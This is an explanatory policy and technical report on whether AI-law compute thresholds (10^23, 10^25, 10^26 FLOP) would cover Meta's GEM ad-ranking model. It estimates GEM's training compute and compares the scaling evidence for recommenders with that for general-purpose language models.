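# Compute-based AI rules and the line between commercial recommender models and general-purpose AI

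## Recommender models, general-purpose models and compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of computation set by law. A developer that uses more than this amount to train an AI model takes on extra legal duties. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most advanced models, both set such a threshold. Lawmakers wrote both with general-purpose models in mind, meaning models that competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, such as the language models inside chatbots. A narrow model performs one task or a few related ones, whatever its size. Until recently, few narrow models were big enough to raise the question of whether they crossed a threshold. That has changed in advertising, where Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, now trains a model for choosing ads on several thousand of the newest AI chips, according to its paper *Training GEM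 at LLM Scale* (2026).

### What an ad-ranking model does

A recommender model predicts what a user will click, watch or buy, and a platform uses the predictions to decide what to show. An ad-ranking model is a recommender model that scores advertisements, and it has to be fast. The systems described in Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) retrieve and rank thousands of ads within milliseconds.

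*LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta's AI group, sorts the model's inputs into four groups: the user (demographics and a list of past actions), the ad (its creative features, landing page and advertiser), earlier dealings between the two, and the context, such as the time and device. In the paper's experiments, the list of past actions ran from 500 to 5,000 entries, each with a time, an action type and an item identifier. Many of the inputs are identifiers like these, which mean nothing as numbers, so the model first looks them up in an embedding table, a large table of learned numbers for users, items and ads. Such tables can make a model's parameter count very large while adding little computation.

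Out of all this come a few numbers between 0 and 1. In symbols:

y = f(user, ad, user–ad history, context)

Here y is a short list of probabilities, one for a click, one for a "conversion" (a purchase or some other action the advertiser wants), and perhaps a few more. Pinterest's design is similar to Meta's. *Multi-Faceted Large Embedding Tables for Pinterest Ads Ranking* (2025) defines the click-through rate as P(click | impression), the probability of a click given that the user saw the ad, and has similar formulas for conversions.

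The probabilities then go into an auction. Suppose one advertiser offers $1 per click and the model gives its ad a 2 percent chance of a click, while another offers $3 and gets 0.5 percent. Showing the first ad is worth 2 cents on average and showing the second 1.5 cents, so in a simple auction the lower bid wins. The model therefore has to estimate each probability accurately, not just rank the ads by how likely they are to be clicked. Engineers train it on past cases in which they know whether a click followed. Xiong and colleagues normally trained each version they tested on 30 billion examples.

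A language model also outputs probabilities, but they are used to generate text. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating these steps can produce a poem or a working program. An ad-ranking model's numbers go to the auction without any such loop. It can't be asked to fix a bug, because it can't take a written request or output text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rely on much the same distinction. Models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in the Commission's view no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

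Internally, though, recommender models and general-purpose models have become more alike. Meta's ad rankers now use transformers, the architecture of language models, and Xiong and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computation brings roughly the same further reduction in the rankers' prediction error. This gives a company that earns its money from ads a reason to keep scaling up.

Meta's Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM) is the natural test case for compute rules because it is the model Meta has scaled up furthest. Meta (2025) described GEM as the largest foundation model for recommendation in the industry, trained at the scale of large language models. Meta mostly uses GEM indirectly, by transferring what it has learned to hundreds of smaller models that deal with users directly. The terminology can be confusing. The tasks Meta lists for GEM are predicting clicks and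 conversions, although "generative" suggests a chatbot or an image generator. "Foundation model" is more confusing, because several American laws use the term for a broadly trained model that developers can adapt to many tasks, while Meta uses it for a model that underlies many ad systems.

### Training compute, FLOP and thresholds

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip runs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP per second the car's speed.

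Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a worked example. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so in a week at full speed it performs about 1.9 × 10^20. The thresholds in AI law sit far above that, and the way people write them hides how far apart they are. Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten. 10^25 looks like a slightly bigger number than 10^23, but it is a hundred times as much:

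| Training compute | Time on one A100 at full speed |
|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | about 10 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 1,000 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 10,000 years |

Developers shorten the wait by running many chips at once. At full speed, ten thousand A100s would perform 10^25 FLOP in a little over five weeks. Real training runs would take rather longer because they never keep their chips at full speed. All three amounts matter in law, since 10^23 appears in the Commission's guidelines, 10^25 in the AI Act and 10^26 in SB 53.

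Regulators already use thresholds in other fields. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote for the state's governor, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and gives more scrutiny to whoever is above it. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer supervision, for example, and businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain federal record-keeping duties. The report acknowledges that most risks rise gradually while a threshold is a sharp cutoff, and that a threshold has to rely on something regulators can measure, even where the risk itself is hard to measure.

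### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers would like to know what a model can do and how much harm it could cause. The Commission considered listing the abilities that make a model general-purpose but concluded that no precise list was feasible. It settled on compute, combined with the type of output, while calling compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The case for using compute rests partly on the disputed claim that models trained with more compute are more capable and so more dangerous, and partly on practical reasons.

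Compute is easier to measure than ability. For most models, it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of training examples, so it reflects both model size and the amount of data. Developers can also calculate it from the chips they used and how long they ran them. Tests of ability have no agreed standard, and developers have plenty of room to influence the results. However, people disagree about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, while the AI Act also counts later work such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data). In 2024, Heim and Koessler considered the difference minor because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as the main run.

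A developer can also estimate training compute before training starts, whereas test results come later and the number of users later still. Large runs cost so much that companies plan them closely, and the model's design and the amount of data are enough for a forecast. A legal duty can therefore begin before the model exists. If the law requires protection against theft, for instance, the developer can have it in place during training.

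Outsiders can check the figure afterwards. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so a regulator can reconstruct the total from their records without seeing the model's design or training data. This works less well for a company that trains on its own machines, as Meta does with GEM, because no outside supplier has billing records.

Compute is expensive, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million, counting only the chips for the final run and assuming a low rental rate. Few universities or start-ups spend that much on one model. SB 53 also reserves some duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) explains. But a fixed threshold gradually covers developers with smaller budgets, because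 the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years, according to an estimate Heim and Koessler cite. The findings in California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) state that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

None of these practical reasons depends on whether a model is narrow or general. An operation used to predict clicks costs as much, and is as easy to count, as one used to predict words. Cost distinguishes rich developers, such as Meta, from poor ones.

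Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold should never alone determine how a model is regulated. Heim and Koessler call it an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer scrutiny, after which evaluations determine what precautions their developers must take. They expect some false alarms because some high-compute models may be of little concern. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) similarly recommends using compute to flag models early and capability tests as the main trigger for safety measures. Direct estimates of risk would be the ideal basis for these measures, but they are still too unreliable to use alone.

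### What a threshold can trigger

How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens under the law once a model is flagged. The law's response can take three main forms, which a single law can combine.

A **duty to disclose** requires the developer to give the government or the public information about the model. Under SB 53, large developers send summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required companies to report planned training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. If a law of this type covers an ad-ranking model by mistake, the developer mostly has to do extra paperwork.

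**A duty to assess and reduce risk.** Beyond reporting, the AI Act requires providers of models it classes as posing "systemic risk" to evaluate them, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. Applying these duties to a recommender model by mistake would therefore impose a greater burden than a reporting rule would. Some of the work would also serve little purpose, because much safety testing consists of asking a model questions, and an ad-ranking model does not accept questions as input.

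**A limit or ban on development.** The clearest current example is California's SB 27, a bill from December 2026 that includes an R&D compute cap, which limits the share of a developer's computing power that may go to building more capable AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, report in *Analyzing SB 27* that the cap would bind developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that SB 11, another bill from the same week, would impose an outright moratorium. Milder proposals would require a permit before large training runs. A false alarm under such a law could stop a company from training a commercial model at all, or use up an allowance meant for something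 else.

Heim and Koessler suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and easier to reverse its consequences should be. If they are right, a count of operations may be good enough for requiring a report but still a poor basis for a ban.

So it matters whether compute rules, as written, separate narrow commercial models such as GEM from general-purpose ones, and whether they do so through the compute threshold or through other wording in the definition. Restricting frontier development may also need different tools from regulating everyday machine learning. An ad system can do harm without any general ability, for example by showing job ads to men and not to women. Heim and Koessler think that discrimination and similar harms call for rules on how people use a model, and that a compute threshold will usually make no sense for such rules.

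## Estimating how much compute an ad-ranking model uses

Whether GEM crosses any of these thresholds depends on its training compute. Meta has not published that figure, but its engineering posts contain enough information to estimate it to within a factor of about four. Under the assumptions explained below, training GEM uses about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP per day, so it would pass 10^25 FLOP in roughly two months.

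### Two formulas

The European Commission's guidelines let developers choose their own method of estimating training compute, and they describe two. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilization, or the share of that peak achieved during training. The guidelines' example is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia A100s. Assuming a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second and 50 percent utilization, the total is 200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5, or about 10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

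The other formula starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the units of training data (for a language model, words or pieces of words). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. To learn from its error, it then works backward through the same layers, which takes about four more. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

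For language models, the two methods roughly agree. *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, compared them on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information to apply both. The estimates typically differed by a factor of about 1.4.

### Why the second formula fails for recommenders

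The second formula assumes that every parameter is used in arithmetic on every token. In an embedding table, almost none are, because each training example uses only the few rows it refers to.

Meta says GEM has trillions of embedding parameters and billions of "dense" ones, which sit in the layers that do the arithmetic. If it had one trillion embedding parameters and one billion dense ones, counting all of them as P would overstate the compute about a thousandfold, enough to turn an estimate of 10^23 into one of 10^26.

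The European Commission offers the formula only for some large language models, and a footnote explains that 6PD covers "non-embedding compute". But the main text defines P as the total number of parameters, so a reader who skips the footnote and applies the formula to GEM will wrongly count its embedding parameters. Researchers who study how language models scale also leave embeddings out of their counts, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes. Including them makes little difference for a large language model, whose vocabulary has perhaps 100,000 entries, but it matters much more for a big recommender, whose vocabulary of users, posts and ads has billions.

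Counting only the dense parameters removes most of the error, but it's unclear what to use for D. A training example for an ad ranker is typically one ad shown to one person, together with that person's past actions. Some layers process every action, while others run once per example, so the 30 billion examples that Xiong and colleagues used could count as 30 billion tokens or, at 1,000 actions each, as 30 trillion.

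Attention, the step in which a transformer compares the entries of a sequence with one another, also takes compute. The amount depends on the length of the sequence as well as on the number of parameters. Meta reduced it in GEM by dividing each history into blocks of 64 entries and comparing entries only within a block. The compute for attention now grows in proportion to the length of the history, rather than with its square as in full attention. The formula doesn't reflect this reduction, because P and D stay the same.

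An engineer at Meta could still work from the model's design. The guidelines give a more general formula, which multiplies the number of passes through the model by the number of operations in each pass. Software tools can count the operations. Outsiders don't have access to that much detail about the design, so the hardware formula is their only practical choice.

### What Meta has disclosed about GEM

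Meta described GEM in two engineering posts, published in November 2025 and August 2026. According to the 2025 post, the model splits its inputs into two streams. One holds sequences, mainly the user's history of clicks, views and other actions. The other holds everything else, such as age, location and ad format, and its layers learn which combinations of these features matter. Further layers alternate between the two streams, so the model can keep using the full history. Older designs lost detail by compressing the history into a short summary early. GEM learns from ordinary posts as well as ads, and it learns across apps, so what people do with video ads on Instagram can improve its predictions for the Facebook feed.

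Figures in the same post illustrate the hardware formula. Meta's new training setup delivered 23 times as much effective compute as its old one, using 16 times as many chips at 1.43 times the utilization (16 × 1.43 = 22.9).

In the 12 months before its August 2026 post, Meta doubled GEM's utilization to 20–25 percent and quadrupled total training FLOP. The higher utilization accounts for a factor of two, so the remaining factor of two must have come from more chips, faster chips or longer training.

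A utilization of 20–25 percent is near the bottom of the 20–60 percent range that Erben and colleagues give as typical for language models. One reason is that user histories vary from hundreds to tens of thousands of entries, so some chips finish early and wait for others. The lookups also require the chips to exchange a lot of data. If Meta solves more of these problems, GEM's compute will rise even with the same number of chips.

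Meta reports that GEM increased ad conversions by 5 percent on Instagram and 3 percent on the Facebook feed in the second quarter of 2025, but it doesn't describe the test behind those figures. In the following quarter, changes to the design doubled the benefit of adding a given amount of data and compute. Meta plans to train GEM on even larger clusters.

### A worked estimate

Meta's posts leave out the exact number of chips, the chip model and its peak speed, and the length of a training run. The estimate therefore needs assumptions for two of the four quantities and gives a total per day rather than per run.

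| Quantity | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips (N) | 4,000 | Assumption; Meta gives "several thousand" |
| Time (L) | 86,400 seconds | One day, since the length of a run is unknown |
| Peak speed (H) | 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second | Assumption for a recent AI chip doing 16-bit arithmetic |
| Utilization (U) | 22% | Within Meta's range of 20–25% |

C = 4,000 × 86,400 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.22 ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP per day

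At that rate, GEM passes 10^23 FLOP in about 14 hours, 10^25 in 58 days and 10^26 in about 19 months. A full year comes to 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Utilization is the smallest source of uncertainty. Raising it from 20 to 25 percent shortens the time needed to reach 10^25 FLOP from 64 days to 51. The chip count matters more, because "several thousand" could mean 3,000 or 8,000, and compute per day is proportional to the number of chips.

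The peak speed is harder to determine because a chip has more than one. On the chips Meta uses, 8-bit arithmetic has twice the peak speed of 16-bit arithmetic, and 4-bit has four times. Using fewer bits makes each number less precise but quicker to process. GEM's training mixes 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and Meta doesn't specify which peak its 20–25 percent refers to. If it refers to the 8-bit peak, H should be 4.5 × 10^15 and the estimate doubles.

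The assumed peak could also be too high. One of Meta's custom routines for GEM reached 1,145 trillion 16-bit operations per second, above the 989 trillion that the European Commission takes as the peak of Nvidia's H100, so the chip must be faster than an H100. But Meta also reports that the routine kept the chip's matrix-multiplying units about 97 percent utilized. Taken at face value, that figure implies a peak of about 1,180 trillion (1.18 × 10^15), roughly half the assumed one. A power limit could explain the gap, since Meta ran at least some of its tests on power-capped chips. In that case, the official peak may still be the right one to use. The table also includes the lower speed.

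| Chips | Peak speed (FLOP per second) | FLOP per day | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1.18 × 10^15 | 6.7 × 10^22 | 149 days | 49 months |
| 3,000 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 78 days | 26 months |
| 4,000 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 58 days | 19 months |
| 8,000 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 3.4 × 10^23 | 29 days | 10 months |
| 4,000 | 4.5 × 10^15 | 3.4 × 10^23 | 29 days | 10 months |
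| 8,000 | 4.5 × 10^15 | 6.8 × 10^23 | 15 days | 5 months |

The rows differ by a factor of ten, but even in the slowest case GEM passes 10^23 FLOP within a day and a half, so there is little doubt that it crosses that threshold. Whether it reaches 10^25 depends largely on how long Meta trains it. Erben and colleagues report that training runs for the most advanced language models usually last two to four months. Under the main assumptions, a GEM run of that length would use between 1.0 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. Reaching 10^26 would take an unusually long run or much more hardware than assumed.

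If GEM's compute quadruples again by August 2027 and the increase comes entirely from faster training, the main estimate rises to 6.8 × 10^23 operations per day. At that rate, training would reach 10^26 operations in about five months.

### How GEM compares with other recommenders

Compute totals for recommenders are hard to find, but Meta published a useful one in 2024. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced HSTU, a design that processes a person's actions much as a language model processes words. Older recommenders had stopped improving at around 200 billion parameters. HSTU models kept improving as their compute grew a thousandfold, and the largest had 1.5 trillion parameters. In live tests, an HSTU ranking model raised the main measure of user engagement by 12.4 percent.

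The HSTU models train continuously, so the paper converts their compute to a yearly figure. Over 365 days, the largest model tested used about as much compute as it took to train GPT-3 or LLaMa-2, a language model from Meta. GPT-3's training compute is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6PD formula. Under the main assumptions above, GEM uses that much in two days and about 200 times as much in a year.

The difference in hardware makes that gap plausible. Zhai and colleagues ran some of their industrial-scale experiments on 64 to 256 H100s per job. At an assumed 20 percent utilization, 64 H100s would perform about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. GEM uses thousands of newer chips.

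HSTU also shows that parameter count can be a very misleading guide to compute. It has 1.5 trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as GPT-3, but the compute it uses, spread over a year, is similar to GPT-3's. Nearly all of its parameters are embeddings, and the largest sequence-processing network the paper describes has only about 176 million parameters.

Recommenders are also unlikely to run out of training data at this scale. In slides for a conference talk, Zhai and colleagues estimate that recommender systems produce 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens per day, compared with the 15 trillion used for the entire training of LLaMa-3. If GEM had 5 billion dense parameters, which is only a guess at what "billions" means, then 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP would be enough to process about 6 trillion tokens per day. Meta could therefore use far more compute on GEM before running out of new data.

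Published information about other companies is less complete. *PLUM* (2025) describes YouTube recommenders that start from Google's Gemini language models and reports how their accuracy improves with compute. Its FLOP counts leave out an earlier training stage that took 10^22 FLOP for each model, so adding them up would underestimate the total. In China, Kuaishou and Meituan have built large recommenders called OneRec and MTGR, respectively. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) classifies OneRec by its task, inputs and architecture, which isn't enough information to apply either formula.

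Databases of large models are of limited help in estimating an ad-ranking model's compute. An early edition of *Tracking large scale AI models*, by the research group Epoch AI, counted 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. All but seven learned from language or text, and those seven used audio, images or game data. Epoch AI's broader collection, *AI models*, draws on sources such as literature reviews, highly cited papers and conference proceedings. If a company doesn't publish a chip count for its commercial recommender, the model could exceed 10^23 FLOP without outsiders being able to confirm it. A regulator that used these lists to predict which models a threshold would cover could easily miss some.

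### Continuous retraining

A language model usually has a main training run with a clear end date, but Meta keeps training GEM on new data to keep it current. GEM's total training compute therefore depends on when the counting starts and stops. On the main assumptions, one month of training would use 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below 10^25. A year would use 6.2 × 10^25, which is between 10^25 and 10^26, and two years would use 1.2 × 10^26, which is above both.

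The European Commission's guidelines count compute over the longest period. The Commission considers a general-purpose model's lifecycle to begin with the large initial training run and to include all later work on the model by the same developer, even after release. A developer whose model starts below 10^25 FLOP therefore has to keep monitoring the total. If a drafter applied this approach to recommenders, a model's total would keep rising as its developer continued to train it.

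A model could then cross a threshold during routine updates, without anyone deciding to build a larger one. Suppose Meta trained GEM for one month on all 4,000 chips and then kept it up to date with 400. It would pass 10^25 FLOP about nine and a half months later. This is probably more realistic than assuming a constant 4,000 chips, since keeping up with new data should take less compute than learning from years of old data, but Meta doesn't publish how much compute it uses for each.

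The shorter count is defensible. The AI Act's explanation of cumulative compute refers to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Daily updates come after deployment, and many of them only keep predictions current as new ads and products appear. A recommender that has trained for two years isn't twice as capable as one that has trained for one. The guidelines also aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Erben and colleagues list continuous training among the developments that make a "training run" hard to define, and leave the problem open.

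If Meta redesigns GEM and trains it from scratch, the compute count starts again at zero. If the new version starts from the old one's parameters, the guidelines add the compute used to train those parameters. Two versions with the same abilities could therefore have very different totals.

### Other counting choices

The rule about reused parameters also matters for the hundreds of smaller models that learn from GEM. One way to transfer what GEM has learned is distillation, in which a smaller model is trained to reproduce the larger one's predictions. The European Commission doesn't count the larger model's training compute toward the smaller model's total in that case. But Meta also lets smaller models incorporate components of larger ones, and the Commission's guidelines do count the earlier compute for reused parameters. A small ad model that needed 10^21 FLOP of its own training would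 keep that total if it learned only from GEM's predictions. The guidelines don't specify whether a model containing a piece of GEM would have to count all of GEM's training compute, which might add more than 10^25 FLOP, or only the share spent on that piece.

The European Commission wants developers to include the compute used to generate synthetic data (data produced by a model) in a model's cumulative total, unless that data is publicly accessible. Discarded data counts too, so a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 would count the compute for all 100. GEM learns mainly from records of what people did, so this rule should add little to its total.

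The compute counted for the smaller models could be higher, because GEM produces training labels for them. Making a prediction takes about a third as much compute as a full training step (two operations per parameter instead of six). If GEM labelled as much data as it trained on, the labelling would use about 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP per day. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train a parent model but don't mention the compute used to run it. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to run a parent model but exclude the compute for synthetic data that other models could reuse, and they treat distillation as an unsettled case.

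The choice of U can also introduce an error. Training uses the intermediate results of the model's predictions, called activations, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so GEM's software discards some and recomputes them. The European Commission lets developers exclude this recomputation. Using Meta's 20–25 percent already excludes it, because that figure is model FLOP utilization (MFU), which counts only the arithmetic the model itself requires. But the Commission's guidelines use the looser term "GPU utilisation", and common monitoring tools use similar terms for the share of time a chip is busy. A chip can be busy 95 percent of the time and still reach only 22 percent of its peak. In that case, putting 95 percent into the formula would overstate the compute more than fourfold.

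Padding can inflate a total in a similar way. Standard software often fills short user histories with blanks until they are all the same length. According to Meta, doing this for GEM would waste up to half the compute, so its engineers wrote software that skips the blanks. A company that processed the blanks and counted those operations could report up to twice as much compute for the same model.

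The guidelines count low-precision operations in full, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. Erben and colleagues defend this by arguing that, for the same number of operations, precision makes only a marginal difference to what the model can do. Counting them equally also means that a company can use up a FLOP allowance faster on the same chips by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

In practice, the speedup is smaller than the doubled peak suggests. Meta's 8-bit attention routines ran more than 1.3 times as fast in one direction and 1.5 times in the other. If a routine runs 1.4 times as fast while the peak doubles, its utilization falls by 30 percent. H and U must therefore refer to the same precision, because combining an 8-bit peak with a utilization measured against the 16-bit peak would wrongly double the estimate.

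The European Commission says a developer's estimate should be accurate to within 30 percent, in the developer's best judgement, and that the developer should document its assumptions. With that margin, a model trained at an estimated 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP per day would cross 10^25 FLOP between day 45 and day 84. Meta should easily be able to meet this standard because it knows its chip count, hours and utilization. An outsider can't, as the tenfold spread in the table above shows.

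Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report estimates from both formulas and use the harmonic mean, an average that falls closer to the smaller number. For a recommender, this would reduce the error from the embedding mistake but not remove it. If the second formula gave a result a thousand times too high, the harmonic mean would be only about twice the hardware estimate. But doubling is enough to push a model that used 6 × 10^24 FLOP over 10^25, so a regulator should check which parameters went into P before averaging the estimates.

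## Deciding whether the two kinds of model warrant different treatment

GEM may well pass 10^25 FLOP, but that is a reason to regulate it like a chatbot's model only if high compute indicates the same danger in both, and the evidence so far suggests it doesn't. In general-purpose models, compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, and so to the harm it could cause. In recommenders, extra compute has improved predictions of what people will click, watch or buy. Not every narrow model is safe, though, and some of the most worrying ones use far less compute than GEM.

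### How compute relates to risk in general-purpose models

Heim and Koessler argue that more compute lowers a model's loss, lower loss brings greater capabilities, and greater capabilities bring greater risk.

Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are. For a language model, it depends on how much probability the model gave to the word that came next. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, a pattern called a scaling law. According to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), this pattern holds for language models as compute increases by a factor of more than ten million.

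Language models are unusual because lowering their loss tends to improve them at many tasks that nobody trained them for, since predicting text well takes some command of grammar, facts, arithmetic and programming. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports a small experiment in which language models similar to GPT-3 performed a recommendation task, predicting people's film ratings, without any training on it. The error fell steadily as the models grew. None of them matched the best specialized system, but they had received only about a hundredth as much training data.

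Greater capabilities bring risk in two ways. First, a model that is good at finding flaws in software can help an attacker as well as a defender, and it can do more damage if it pursues aims its developer never intended. Second, people use a capable model more widely and rely on it more, so its failures matter more.

Heim and Koessler accept that all three steps are loose. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although further scaling sometimes reversed the decline. Other abilities seem to appear suddenly. The risk from a given ability also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. They conclude that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk".

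They discuss specialized models only briefly, but they give a test for them. A compute threshold for a particular domain makes sense only if compute and risk are strongly related there and the number of developers above the threshold is manageable. Ad-ranking models easily meet the second condition, since very few companies can train one on thousands of chips. It is much more doubtful that these models meet the first.

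### What extra compute buys in a recommender

More compute clearly lowers loss in recommenders. The most detailed evidence comes from the *LLaTTE* experiments at Meta, in which Xiong and colleagues trained each version of their model on 30 billion examples, using 128 H100 chips. They varied the part that reads a user's past actions and kept the rest fixed.

Their measure was normalized entropy (NE):

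NE = average log loss ÷ entropy of the overall click rate

Normalized entropy (NE) is a model's log loss divided by the log loss of always predicting the average click rate. Log loss is high when a model gives a low probability to what actually happened, so a lower NE is better. An NE of 1 means the model does no better than always predicting the average. For example, if people click on 2 percent of ads, predicting 2 percent every time gives a log loss of about 0.098. A model with a log loss of 0.080 then has an NE of about 0.82.

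Meta considers a 0.02 percent reduction in NE statistically significant and large enough to affect revenue. In this example, that would lower NE from 0.8200 to about 0.8198. Each tenfold increase in compute reduced the large model's NE by roughly 0.1 percent, about five times that threshold.

The improvement also depended on how the engineers used the compute and what inputs they gave the model. A model with eight layers and a width of 256 (the length of the list of numbers that represents each action) cut NE by 0.17 percent. One with two layers and a width of 1,024 cut it by only 0.08 percent, despite using about 60 percent more compute in the part that processes past actions. When the model received only identifiers for past posts and ads, going from one layer to four improved NE by 0.07 percentage points. The same change improved NE by 0.118 points when the model also received descriptions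 of their content, some of them from Meta's Llama language models.

The large model in these experiments summarizes each user's history in advance for a smaller model, which ranks the ads. About half of the improvement carries over to the smaller model. In live tests on Facebook, the complete system cut NE by 0.25 percent and raised conversions by 4.3 percent. Xiong and colleagues value the gain at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

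Two of the test versions made useful gains with little compute. Each improved the final ranker's NE by 0.07 percent, more than three times what Meta considers significant, and needed about 12 billion operations per example. If that figure covers only making a prediction, training takes about three times as much per example, or 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP for 30 billion examples. That is roughly a hundredth of 10^23 FLOP, the lowest of the EU and California thresholds.

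Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, gained more advertising revenue from a larger version of its ad recommender, GR4AD, than from a smaller one. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports A/B tests, which randomly assign live traffic to different systems, on four sizes of the model. The smallest, with 0.03 billion parameters, raised advertising revenue by 2.13 percent over the company's earlier system. The largest, with 0.32 billion, raised it by 4.43 percent, so a roughly tenfold increase in size about doubled the gain.

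Kuaishou got a similar improvement without any extra training. GR4AD builds several candidate ads at once, and engineers can choose how many it considers. Raising that number from 128 to 1,024 in the 0.16-billion-parameter version increased the revenue gain from 2.33 to 4.21 percent. The extra computation happens when the model is in use, so training compute doesn't include it.

Scaling doesn't help every recommendation task equally. Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, enlarged a Netflix model from 2 million to 1 billion parameters, not counting embeddings or the output layer. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the title a person goes on to choose is ranked first, half a point if it is second, a third if it is third, and so on. Then they fitted a curve to the results:

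P(N) = P₀ − (N/N₀)^(−a)

P is the score, N is the number of parameters, and N₀ and a describe how fast the score improves. P₀ is the ceiling the score approaches as the model grows. For predicting short-term viewing, the ceiling was about 0.60, and the largest model had nearly reached it. For predicting long-term taste, the ceiling was lower, at about 0.31, but there was more room for improvement. On one such task, the largest model scored 22.5 percent higher than the smallest.

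Meta, by contrast, reports "no signs of saturation" in its ad models. Other studies also find smooth improvement. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) tested more than 40 changes to models, data and training methods, and the loss still followed a power law in every case. *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) found a similar pattern, but the optimal share of extra compute to put into data was larger than for language models.

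A company therefore has good reason to keep spending compute on its recommender. In all these studies, the models improved only at tasks they already performed.

### Whether scaling produces new kinds of ability

Researchers who worry about scaling language models are partly concerned that larger models may gain unexpected abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* defines emergent abilities as those "not present in smaller-scale models but … present in large-scale models", so researchers cannot predict them by extending the trend from smaller models. If recommenders also gained abilities this way, a compute threshold would be a sensible precaution for them too.

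None of the recommender studies above reports such an ability, but this is limited evidence that the models lack one. The studies measured loss, ranking accuracy and revenue, which wouldn't show an ability that nobody tested for. Researchers also can't look for one by asking GEM questions.

The limited output of these models is a better reason for confidence. Even GR4AD, which generates output piece by piece as a language model does, produces only short codes that identify ads. It might internally represent something sophisticated about human behavior, but it cannot write malware or explain how to make a weapon.

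Some recommenders generalize to new settings. *RecGPT* (2025) describes a model that makes recommendations in domains it wasn't trained on. Its developers trained five versions on between 5 and 100 percent of their data, and performance in the new domains improved steadily but gradually as the amount of data increased. The task was still recommendation, though.

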